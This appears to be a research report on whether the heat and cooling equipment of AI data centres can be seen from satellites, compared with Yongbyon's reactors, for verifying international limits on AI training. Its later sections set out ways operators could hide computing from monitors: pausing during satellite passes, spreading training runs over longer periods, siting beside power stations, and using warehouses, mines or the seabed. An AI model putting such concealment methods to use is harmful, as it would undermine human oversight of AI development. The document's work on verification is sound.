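An AI data centre, like an enrichment hall, turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat. The current that switches a chip's transistors warms the chip, and the fans and pumps that carry this heat away add their own. Only a negligible amount of energy leaves as light in optical fibres. A large AI site draws hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity as any enrichment hall at Yongbyon.

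Some of a data centre's electricity goes to cooling equipment, transformers and power supplies rather than to the computers. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* assumes that a site's peak power draw is 1.2 times its IT load (the power its computers use) at companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere.

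Some sites also burn gas in their own turbines. If a turbine converts 35 per cent of the gas's energy into electricity, an assumed but typical figure, it releases nearly two megawatts of heat in its exhaust for every megawatt it generates. A 100 MW data centre powered entirely by such turbines would give off almost 300 MW of heat, including the exhaust.

### How many chips 25 MW can run

A data centre drawing 25 MW sheds about as much heat as the 5 MWe reactor does at nominal power, and one drawing 100 MW sheds about as much as the ELWR. Both would be small for AI data centres. Epoch AI lists 99 of them with a combined IT capacity of 15.7 GW, or about 160 MW each on average, and puts their total power 20 to 50 per cent higher. At full draw, the average site listed would give off roughly twice as much heat as the ELWR.

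One of the largest sites, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, passed 1 GW in March 2026, according to *New Look, New Tools*, a newsletter from Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. Cleanview puts Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, at 1.8 GW of active power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from September 2026, puts it at about 946 MW. The estimates differ by about a factor of two, which is a lot for a site that many people watch, though they may cover different equipment or different months. Even the lower figure is nearly 40 times the heat output of the 5 MWe reactor.

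To estimate the number of chips from a site's power in megawatts, an analyst needs the power draw of one chip and an allowance for the other equipment. Nvidia's B200, a chip common in sites that opened in 2025, draws up to about 1.2 kW in the company's rack-sized systems. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server, the network and other IT equipment, which gives about 2.1 kW of IT load per chip.

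The last column of the table uses another measure, the H100-equivalent. It is the number of Nvidia H100s, an older chip, that would match a site's computing performance. Epoch AI's estimates for four sites range from about 700 to 1,400 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT load:

- **Epoch AI's *STACK Infrastructure NVA02* (2025), in Virginia:** 61,000 at 85 MW.
- **Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, in Nebraska:** 199,000 at 237 MW.
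- **Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*:** 151,000 at 133 MW.
- **Epoch AI's *Google Waltham Cross*, in Britain:** 124,000 at 88 MW.

| Total draw of the site | IT load (peak draw 1.4 to 1.2 times as high) | Nvidia B200s | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | 18–21 MW | 8,600–10,000 | 13,000–29,000 |
| 100 MW | 71–83 MW | 34,000–40,000 | 51,000–117,000 |

As a rough check, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists xAI's first Colossus site, in Memphis, at 200,000 chips and an expected 300 MW. That is 1.5 kW per chip, including cooling, so 25 MW would run nearly 17,000 of them. The table gives a lower count for the B200, probably because many of the Memphis chips are older models that draw less power. Chips that draw more than the B200 would lower the count further, though each would probably do more work.

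### How the heat leaves

Most data centres send their heat into the air rather than a river, either directly from hot coils or by evaporating water.

In a dry system, fans blow outside air over coils that carry heat from the computers. The coils may belong to a chiller, which works like a refrigerator, or to a simpler dry cooler. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that the air leaves such equipment 8 to 14 °C warmer than it entered. To remove 25 MW at that rise, the fans must move between about 1,500 and 2,600 cubic metres of air a second, so the equipment takes up a lot of room outdoors. From above, it looks like rows of boxes with many small fans on top. The fans are visible only in images with pixels of about 30 centimetres or less.

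Dry air gives off little radiation at the wavelengths thermal sensors record, so a data centre's plume of hot air is nearly invisible to them. They detect the warm coils, fan housings and surrounding roof instead. At Yongbyon, a satellite can measure the surface of the warm water directly.

In an evaporative system, water from the building trickles through a tower while a fan draws air past it, and the water that evaporates carries off most of the heat. The plume would look much like the one over the 5 MWe reactor's old cooling tower, and warm weather could hide it too. On a hot, dry day the moist air leaving the tower can be cooler than the air around it, so a thermal image could show little.

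Evaporative towers are compact. Epoch AI counted seven on one Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated that they could remove about 210 MW of heat, almost exactly the capacity given in a permit document. At that rate, one tower could remove all the heat from the 5 MWe reactor.

A data centre could also draw water from a river, lake or the sea and return it warm, as Yongbyon's reactors do, and would then leave the same evidence. A small river would be too small for the largest sites, since 1 GW would heat the entire Kuryong by nearly 50 °C at the low flow of 5 cubic metres a second assumed earlier. None of the published measurements described below comes from a site cooled this way.

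Some data halls have little visible cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI, the standard Amazon Web Services building has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as each rack of computers draws more power. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) reports that ordinary racks draw 7 to 10 kW and AI racks 30 to 100 kW.

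### Thermal images and temperature surveys

The sharpest published thermal image of a data centre shows a bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) released it that December and advertised it as showing "near-real-time activity". However, Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that HotSat-1 took the image before its camera failed in 2023, so it was about two years old when released.

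In the image, chillers, transformers and electrical yards have distinct heat patterns, which SatVu takes to show which parts of the site were active. That is plausible, because a transformer carrying no current soon cools to the temperature of its surroundings. But SatVu did not compare the image with the operator's records, so nobody outside the company can say how often the reading is right. The site is also an easy case because it uses so much power. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* gives its consumption as 700 MW, 28 times the heat output of the 5 MWe reactor.

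Landsat's free images are much coarser, but a big hall still fills several pixels, so Landsat can measure its roof temperature. Friedland (2025) published a Landsat 8 thermal image of QTS Atlanta 1, a large data centre in Georgia, using data from the first five months of 2022. Separating the computers' heat from the sun's is harder, as it was at Yongbyon's enrichment halls.

Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, claimed a much larger effect. They used land surface temperatures from NASA's MODIS sensors for 2004 to 2024, on a 500-metre grid, to study 8,472 data centres outside dense cities. For each, they compared the surface temperature after it opened with the average of the five years before. The ground was 2.07 °C warmer on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. They also found a rise of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away, and some effect out to 10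 km.

Heat from the computers can't explain this warming. If it could, satellites could find data centres very easily. A circle with a radius of 4.5 km covers about 64 square kilometres. If the ground loses 15 watts per square metre for each degree it is above the air, the value used earlier for Yongbyon's roofs, keeping that circle 1 °C warmer takes about 950 MW. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, points out that most sites in the sample draw only 10 to 20 MW.

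Judge writes for the Uptime Institute, which sells certification to the data-centre industry, so he has some interest in playing the effect down, but his arithmetic is sound. He argues that concrete roofs and car parks alone could warm the ground by 2 °C. Roofs would explain the size of the rise near the buildings better than waste heat does, but not its timing. Marinoni and colleagues found that the temperature jumped in the month of opening, whereas builders finish a roof months earlier. Waste heat shouldn't cause a jump either, because sites fill with computers gradually. The jump may come from how the study processed its data.

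Measurements on the ground found a smaller effect. Between June and October 2025, researchers at Arizona State University drove cars fitted with temperature sensors upwind and downwind of four data centres of 36 to 169 MW around Phoenix. The air downwind was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average and at most about 2.2 °C warmer, and they could detect the difference up to about 500 metres away. This is a better test of waste heat than the MODIS study because it compares two sides of the same site at the same moment. The results also suggest that the warming would be hard to detect by satellite, because the average is smaller than the 1.1 °C error of the best Landsat correction and the warming is in the air, which satellites of this kind hardly detect.

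### Estimating capacity from cooling equipment

The most developed way of measuring a data centre from above uses no temperatures at all. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, identifies their type, and measures their fans and floor area. It then applies a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products:

IT load = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment must also remove. Multiplying the result by 1.2 or 1.4 gives the site's total power draw.

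Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true figure. Where it had some other reference, such as a figure based on the number of chips, its model gave 77 to 118 per cent of the reference value. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so when it estimates 100 MW, the true capacity is usually between about 70 and 140 MW. Manufacturers' specifications allow an error of up to a factor of two.

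The range of 77 to 118 per cent probably understates the model's error. Epoch AI says in a note that the largest error was higher before it tuned the model using the reference data. A model usually fits the cases it was tuned on better than new ones, so the factor of 1.4 is the safer guide.

Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a far bigger error. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because it took the air-cooled condensers there for evaporative towers. It could catch the error because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. A smaller error, such as estimating 60 MW for a 40 MW site, would look plausible.

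Other documents often narrow the estimate. Epoch AI had six sources that put each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at between 139 and 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. The Federation of American Scientists gives Epoch AI's range for the first Colossus site as roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with the published 300 MW. Permits and utility announcements help a lot in the United States, but an analyst studying a secretive country would have fewer of them.

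Even so, this is a better estimate than anyone has of the 5 MWe reactor's actual power. But like the reactor's nominal power, it is an estimate of capacity rather than use, since a data centre with half its racks empty can have a full set of chillers outside.

### Installed capacity or changing load

Nearly all the published evidence on data centres concerns their capacity. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for following construction than activity, because little changes outside a finished building. It compared images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by the builder, Khazna. The company said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion around August. Images taken before the roof goes on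 can also show how the builders mean to arrange the racks, much as similar images helped the IAEA to recognise the new enrichment hall at Yongbyon.

Turning fans are one sign that a data centre is operating. Epoch AI judged that two buildings at Meta's Eagle Mountain site were running because many of the cooling fans had coloured smears in the satellite image and cars were parked at the entrances. A satellite camera usually records each colour a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade appears in a slightly different place in each. The smears are good evidence that the fans were turning, but fans also turn during commissioning tests, just as pumps at Yongbyon sometimes run without the reactor. The number of fans needed also depends on the weather, since fewer fans can remove the same heat on a cold day.

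The same control system makes temperature a poor measure of load. Reactor pumps may run at a fixed rate, so the water leaves warmer when the power rises. But data-centre operators commonly speed up the fans to hold the inside temperature steady, so more load produces more air at about the same temperature. An analyst might still count the units in use from a sharp thermal image. That count is probably the best measure of load a satellite could offer, but only if the analyst allows for the weather.

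SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) goes further and tells investors that thermal images can show when a data centre goes live, often days or weeks before an announcement, and how its load shifts with workload. It also promises monitoring regardless of weather, although cloud blocks thermal infrared. Its only data-centre example is the single image of Rockdale.

Supporting the claim would take a series of images, which SatVu has published for other kinds of site. SatVu's *High res high confidence* describes the 2023 ELWR series and images of a steel plant at Dunkirk that show when work stopped and resumed. According to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), its new satellite imaged a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced the plant's first products from domestic crude. The satellite's first released pictures showed three energy sites and no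 data centre. The method should be able to show a data centre starting up or one of its buildings standing idle, but nobody has yet published a test against the operator's records. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones to tell when a site has started, which isn't possible over Yongbyon.

### How the load varies over time

The 5 MWe reactor sometimes stops completely for weeks, and analysts can see those stops in satellite images. Most changes in a data centre's load are too fast or too small for a satellite to detect.

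Training a large AI model keeps thousands of chips busy together. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, a 2026 review, describes training runs that hold the chips at or near rated power for several days to several months, with utilisation often approaching 80 per cent. Hour by hour, this resembles a steady industrial load. The load from inference, or answering users' requests, rises and falls over the day and the week, and jumps when an event prompts many people to send requests at once.

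An AI data centre's power use may vary only modestly over a day. For a sample day, *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) gives load factors (average power divided by peak power) of 98.68 per cent for training, 92.28 per cent for inference and 95.38 per cent for a mixture. If the inference load rises and falls evenly, its lowest point is about 15 per cent below its peak. These profiles are synthetic, from a tool meant for cases without measured data, and each kind of work has a different sample day. They reflect what engineers expect and aren't evidence that real loads behave that way.

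*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) recorded the power of individual servers as they trained and ran AI models, then scaled the results up to a whole facility. Both kinds of work caused sharp swings in power, which varied with the model and the number of servers. Even with every server in use, the simulated facility drew only 73 to 80 per cent of its rated capacity. Treating the rated capacity as the actual load would therefore overstate the heat by a quarter or more. The simulation left out cooling and power losses, which may be under 10 per cent of the total at the most modern sites, according to the study.

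Training causes the quickest changes in power. The chips repeatedly finish a step and then wait while they exchange results, and their power dips during each wait. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also describes faster fluctuations, of 5 to 30 cycles a second, within the high-power part of each cycle. Power dips for longer when the computers pause to save their progress (checkpointing). Inference uses smaller groups of synchronised servers, so its fluctuations are smaller.

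An electricity meter might detect this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the load behind a single meter as one large training run over a background of smaller jobs, and compares it with the load at the same site when inference replaces the large run. A satellite could not detect the rhythm, because the cooling water smooths the changes out. If the computers at a 25 MW site with 200 tonnes of water in its cooling loop stopped completely for one second, the water would end up about 0.03 °C cooler than otherwise. A one-minute pause would leave it nearly 2 °C cooler, but a satellite would have to pass during the pause or just after it.

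Average heat is not a promising way to tell training from inference either. Under the synthetic load factors, two sites that both peak at 100 MW would average about 99 MW for training and 92 MW for inference. The 7 MW difference is more than a quarter of the 5 MWe reactor's heat, but much smaller than the error of any method that works from cooling equipment. A thermal satellite might do better by comparing night with day at one site, though the weather also changes between night and day and would affect the comparison more than the change in computing load.

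### Reactor and data centre side by side

At a data centre, power equipment is often easier to see than heat. Rows of backup generators, a substation and sometimes gas turbines stand outside the building. In April 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 turbines at the first Colossus site, where xAI had permits for 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. However, some substations are inside buildings, and a substation beside a data centre may serve something else.

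| | Yongbyon's reactors | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Nominally 25 MWt for the 5 MWe reactor and 100 MWt for the ELWR | Nearly equal to the electricity it draws, from a few megawatts to 1 GW or more |
| Usual route | River water, returned warm at an outfall | Air, through dry coils or evaporative towers; occasionally once-through water |
| Constancy | Steady for days to months, then a stop; decay heat continues after shutdown | Nearly flat in training, with a daily and weekly rhythm in serving users; can stop at once, with no decay heat |
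| Tie to a river | Close: the reactors need a large flow whenever they run | None for dry cooling; towers need about a hundredth of the water that a river cooling loop uses |
| Smallest useful size | About 25 MWt for up to 7 kg of plutonium a year; a 5 MWt reactor would make little more than 1 kg | No clear minimum: 5 MW can run about 2,000 B200s. Published satellite methods mostly concern sites of at least 50–100 MW |
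| Other signatures | Steam, snowmelt, dam and pump works, fuel handling, reprocessing | Large flat roofs, cooling units, substations, backup generators, gas turbines |

The 5 MWe reactor's heat is a rough measure of the plutonium in its fuel, whatever the operators intended. But a megawatt-day in a data centre could represent about 500 to 1,200 H100-equivalents working for a day, going by Epoch AI's estimates for the four sites above. The heat is also the same whether the chips are training a model, answering questions or mining bitcoin.

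## Could heat reveal a hidden AI computing site?

Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would pause or limit the training of the most powerful AI systems. Monitors enforcing such an agreement could use heat to confirm that a known data centre is switched off, to estimate how hard a known data centre is working, or to find one that its owner has hidden. Experience at Yongbyon is mainly relevant to the first of these. Analysts have spent years judging whether two known reactors there are running, but they have done much worse at estimating the reactors' power and have never found a reactor by its heat.

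### Watching a known site

A data centre that stays off for months should be fairly easy to recognise. Unlike a reactor, it produces no decay heat after shutdown, so its cooling coils would soon be no warmer than nearby metal. The nearest equivalent at Yongbyon is the 5 MWe reactor's shutdown from December 2018 to July 2021, when the IAEA saw no sign of operation.

Such a check could be useful to monitors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI chips. One is a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. The treaty would require owners to power off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify, and inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off.

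Operators who wanted to cheat could pause the computers whenever a satellite passed. Landsat passes every eight days on a published timetable. Pausing for an hour around each pass would give the cooling water enough time to lose its warmth, and would reduce the computers' running time by about 0.5 per cent. Hiding from six commercial satellites a day, at half an hour each, would reduce it by an eighth. A reactor's operators, by contrast, would have to shut down and restart the plant for every pass. Monitors could make cheating harder by ordering images from several companies at irregular times, but an electricity meter or a camera at the site would work better.

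Operators could also run a small part of a large site. Running 2 per cent of a 1 GW data centre gives off 20 MW of heat, nearly as much as the 5 MWe reactor. A sharp thermal image might show one warm building among cold ones, but the operators could spread the same work across all of them.

Estimating how heavily a known data centre is used would be more difficult. Monitors would have to allow for the weather, the fan settings and any empty racks before they could tell whether a site was running at a quarter or half of its capacity.

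At Yongbyon, the closest thing to a test of finding an unknown site went badly. North Korea fitted out its first enrichment hall inside the country's most closely watched nuclear complex, and the public learned of it only when officials showed it to Siegfried Hecker's delegation.

### How many flagged sites would be hidden computing?

Suppose that a country has 10,000 industrial sites warm enough to stand out in a thermal image, and that five of them are hidden AI data centres. Suppose also that a test flags 90 per cent of the hidden data centres and 5 per cent of the ordinary sites. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged site is hidden computing:

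P(hidden | flagged) = d h / [d h + f (1 − h)]

Here h is the share of all sites that are hidden data centres (5 in 10,000), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. On average, the test flags 4.5 hidden data centres and about 500 ordinary sites, so fewer than one flagged site in a hundred is a hidden data centre. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Case | Hidden sites flagged | Ordinary sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is hidden computing |
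|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% |
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 4.5 | 100 | 4.3% |
| 50% detection because of concealment, 5% false alarms | 2.5 | 500 | 0.5% |
| Two independent tests, each with 90% detection and 5% false alarms | 4 | 25 | 14% |

The same test is far more useful at Yongbyon, where analysts start with even odds that a reactor is running. If the test detects 90 per cent of running reactors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of idle ones, a positive result raises the chance that the reactor is running to 95 per cent. In the search for a hidden computing site, monitors would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 2,200 for a positive result to be right half the time.

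All these inputs are assumptions, but 10,000 warm sites is a reasonable order of magnitude for a large country. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Smelters, paper mills, chemical works, chip factories, big hospitals and bitcoin mines also run day and night. The US government has counted 137 bitcoin mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10 GW. Monitors could remove declared and familiar sites from the list, which would help a great deal in a country that publishes permits and much less elsewhere.

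There is a little evidence on the detection rate. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a classifier that recognises data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it detected every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They don't report how often it mistook other buildings for data centres, and the search depends on that rate.

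Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining satellite images with electricity records, which they call independent channels. The last row of the table shows how much that could help at best. A site that causes a false alarm in one test is likely to cause one in the other, since a paper mill, for example, is warm and draws steady power.

### Syria's reactor at Al Kibar

Intelligence agencies have found a hidden reactor before it ran, at Al Kibar in eastern Syria. On 6 September 2007, aircraft reported to be Israeli destroyed a tall, box-shaped building near the Euphrates. The following April, US officials told Congress that it had been a nuclear reactor under construction and that North Korea had cooperated with Syria for more than a decade. The building resembled the one housing Yongbyon's 5 MWe reactor, according to *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security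 organisation in Washington. Syria denied any covert nuclear work. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

Heat played no part in the discovery of Syria's reactor, because the reactor never produced any. It was attacked before it was loaded with fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *US convinced of Syria's covert activity*. The CIA thought the plant could have begun start-up at any time from August 2007, and that testing would probably take weeks to months.

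Even a running reactor might have been hard to find by its heat. The Syrians built no cooling tower and buried the pipes that were to carry river water. Assuming the Euphrates flowed at 500 cubic metres a second, 25 MW of heat from the reactor would have warmed the river by about 0.01 °C once mixed. Analysts could have seen a warm plume only near the outfall, and probably only with thermal images sharper than Landsat 7's, whose pixels covered 60 metres.

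Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, said in a speech quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2008) that a foreign partner's report first identified the building as a reactor like one in North Korea. The CIA had already marked the building as suspicious in satellite images. He said his analysts would soon have identified it as a reactor without the partner's help, because in the spring of 2007 the builders laid pipes to the river for a "massive cooling system."

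Hayden had an interest in showing that his agency would have managed alone, and many pipes run from the Euphrates to farms and waterworks. The pipes were convincing because the analysts already suspected the building. Still, they were a visible sign of the reactor's need for cooling, months before there was any heat to see. The most direct evidence was a set of photographs taken on the ground, which officials showed when they briefed Congress. These were photographs of what appeared to be reactor components, and of extra outer walls that disguised the building's shape.

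Outside analysts examined the site only after the attack. In October 2007 the Institute for Science and International Security published a commercial image taken nearly a month before the bombing. It showed a building shaped like Yongbyon's and a smaller one on the river that looked like a pump house, according to Fox News' *Satellite Images Show Syrian Facility Resembling N. Korean Nuke Reactor*. The Institute cautioned that construction wasn't far enough along for a definite comparison.

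The lack of a cooling tower at the Syrian site did not rule out a reactor. Yongbyon's 5 MWe reactor has run without one since 2013, and in 2008 Arms Control Wonk cited calculations that Syria could have cooled a reactor of that size from the river without unreasonable pumping. It also suggested that the Syrian reactor might have been smaller, making about 1 kg of plutonium a year where Yongbyon's could make 5 to 7 kg. Some sceptics still thought the missing tower ruled a reactor out. Porter (2017), in an opinion article, quotes the nuclear engineer Yousry Abushady, who asked how a gas-cooled reactor could work in a desert without a cooling tower. Abushady also noted that Yongbyon's reactor had at least 20 supporting buildings, while the Syrian site had no significant ones.

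The water supply remained in dispute. SIPRI's *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* (2015) traced a pipeline, clearly visible by 2007, from a water treatment plant to the bombed building, which would suggest an ordinary water supply. According to the CIA, the Syrians cleared the wreckage after the attack, put up a new building and connected the old coolant pipes to an existing treatment plant. If the 2007 image was taken after the September attack, both accounts could describe the same pipe.

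An analyst looking for a cooling tower like Yongbyon's would have missed Al Kibar. Arms Control Wonk's *Syria's Short Stack* (2008) calls the absence of both the tower and the tall stack that stand out at Yongbyon puzzling, and draws its explanation from the Institute's study of Syrian deception. Someone hiding a site can read the same published studies and leave out the features they identify.

### What helps a concealer

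AI computing is easier to hide than a reactor because it can be made smaller. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. MIRI's draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit is 10²⁵ in a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ in proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre.

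The next table converts these limits into heat, assuming that each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak, and accounts for 1 kW of a site's power.

| Limit on training | Smallest site that reaches it in a month | Smallest site that reaches it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 H100s, 1 MW | 80 H100s, 80 kW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 H100s, 10 MW | 800 H100s, 0.8 MW |
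| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1 million H100s, 1 GW | 80,000 H100s, 80 MW |

Someone hiding a computing site can therefore cut the rate at which it gives off heat to a twelfth by spreading the work over a year instead of a month. Few developers would want to wait that long, because better chips and methods would appear in the meantime, but somebody evading a ban might have no better choice. MIRI's draft would also require monitoring of groups of chips from 16 H100s upwards. Sixteen H100s give off about as much heat as a household boiler, so nobody could enforce that rule from the air.

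Small sites also look ordinary. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Even a site with 10,000 needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor for its computers. Cooling towers would be unusual beside such a small building, since only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have one. But 43 per cent of larger buildings do, so someone hiding the computers could simply put them in a big warehouse.

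An operator can also hide a site beside something that gives off much more heat. A gas power station that generates 500 MW at 50 per cent efficiency gives off another 500 MW as waste heat. A 10 MW computing hall next door would add 2 per cent to that heat and could take its electricity straight from the plant, without its own grid connection.

Heat near a suspicious site may also come from something else. In June 2025, shortly before the United States bombed Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant, a weather satellite detected a strong heat source nearby. Another pass 26 minutes later detected it again. The Payne Institute judged in *Infrared Anomaly Near Fordow* that the heat probably came from attacks on air-defence launch pads, since it was close to the plant but not at it.

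A site in a mine would still have to get rid of its heat, because rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb tens of megawatts for long. Removing 25 MW with air that moves at ten metres a second and warms by 8 to 14 °C would take shafts with a total cross-section of roughly 150 to 260 square metres. Many mines already have shafts and pump out warm air and water.

The sea would hide heat better. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) uses the same heat balance as for a river to assess a seabed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, drawing 150 to 200 MW. If 200 MW enters a current 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep, the water warms by less than 0.3 °C when the current is faster than about 0.17 metres a second, as most coastal currents are. Surface temperature naturally varies by at least 0.3 °C. In nearly still water under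 a warm summer surface layer, 150 MW could raise the surface temperature by about 2.4 °C, so the operators would have to avoid lakes and sheltered inlets to stay hidden.

Teague and colleagues also discount SatVu's sharp images because its satellite can't measure absolute sea temperature. That limitation matters less than they imply, since a plume would still appear warmer than the surrounding water in the same image, but their argument about currents is enough on its own.

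They nevertheless think the seabed is an unlikely hiding place, mainly because large training runs need constant repairs. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A technician on land can reseat a loose cable in minutes, but the operators of a sealed pod would have to raise the pod or build in many spare connections. Teague and colleagues think an ordinary industrial building would be a much easier disguise.

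### What helps a monitor

A computing job that needs a large site is harder to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them, and that concealing a site of 100,000 would be difficult.

Researchers using open sources have found much less than that in practice. By late 2025, Epoch AI had located sites housing about 15 per cent of the world's leading AI chips. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, describes that 15 per cent as the share still hidden, which seems to be a misreading. Epoch AI looked for the biggest sites and relied on news and permits. It acknowledges that it may be missing many sites under 100 MW, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. If obscure sites escape notice in the United States, where nobody has much reason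 to conceal them, deliberately hidden sites elsewhere will be harder to find.

Monitors have the best chance of finding a hidden site while it is being built, as was the case at Al Kibar. Even the undersea site would be exposed during construction, according to Teague and colleagues, because only 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables it would need and most of them can be tracked. Converting a warehouse is far less conspicuous, and if a site was finished before the agreement began, monitors can see its construction only if somebody happened to photograph it.

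Utilities would notice a new customer drawing 10 MW around the clock, though many factories also use that much power continuously. Operators can avoid the grid by burning gas on site, but the exhaust nearly triples the heat released, and the gas has to arrive by pipeline or lorry.

The chip supply is probably the most useful place to look. A handful of companies make nearly all of the chips, and Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of some 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. At 1 kW each, a million chips would draw about 1 GW.

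Smuggling makes those records less reliable. Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median, 660,000, is about 3 per cent of the world's stock. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, used public records to trace some of the smuggling. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, and that 50 export shipments worth about 13.4 million dollars had been diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At the price the universities paid, those shipments would hold fewer than 500 chips. Trade records can evidently expose individual deals but miss most of the smuggling.

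Workers could also expose a hidden operation. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a training run split among tens of thousands of small sites. No single site would give off enough heat to notice, but technicians would have to visit each one to set it up and maintain it. MIRI argues that the organisers could never be sure that every technician would keep quiet, especially if a treaty protected whistleblowers.

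### What the heat leaves out

Even if monitors found a warm building and could show that it was full of computers, they wouldn't know whether it was doing AI work, because a bitcoin mine drawing the same power gives off the same heat.

They also would not know whether the work was allowed. An agreement might let a company serve an existing model to customers but not train a new one, or allow training up to a limit. Two buildings with the same chips and the same average load would look alike even if one complied with the agreement and the other broke it. Epoch AI says that even with a perfect analysis of a data centre, it may not know who uses the site or how much.

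An electricity meter could reveal AI training better than heat measurements, because training makes the power rise and fall in a regular rhythm that cooling water smooths out. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* develops a detector that follows this rhythm even as its frequency drifts, and estimates what it would cost an operator to disguise it. The detector was tested on simulated power traces because real ones weren't available. The method also needs a meter at the site, so it could check a declared data centre but not find a hidden one.

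### Thermal images in proposals for AI agreements

Published proposals treat thermal images as one tool among many. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate infrared satellites as highly feasible and usable within a year. They suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because its chips run and need cooling constantly. They expect that data centres would be hard to tell from other industrial buildings in visible images, and that AI data centres probably couldn't be told from other data centres.

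The constant-temperature test would need images from both day and night, and sunlight would interfere with the daytime ones. In morning sun of 500 watts per square metre, two hectares of roof receive as much heat as a 10 MW data centre gives off. Landsat's images of Yongbyon's older enrichment halls showed strong heat patterns only when the sun was high enough. A cold store or a telephone exchange could also pass the test, since its cooling runs all day.

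Baker and colleagues (2025) are more guarded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They say that satellite or aerial images, including infrared ones, could help identify hidden data centres, especially alongside inspections of suspect sites. They also suggest adopting the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design, so that a declared data centre can't contain a secret room.

Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold of 10 MW is the nearest thing to an estimate of how small a site satellites could find. But it is based on recognising cooling equipment in visible images, and they group visible and infrared satellites together. Nobody seems to have published a figure for what thermal images would add. They say that the threshold rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a country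 deliberately conceals them. They conclude that as the amount of computing that matters shrinks, detection would fail before the other parts of an agreement.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about finding chips. In *Plan A* (July 2026), it imagines the United States and China jointly controlling AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group estimates the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They would rely mainly on customer records and the size of the largest sites.

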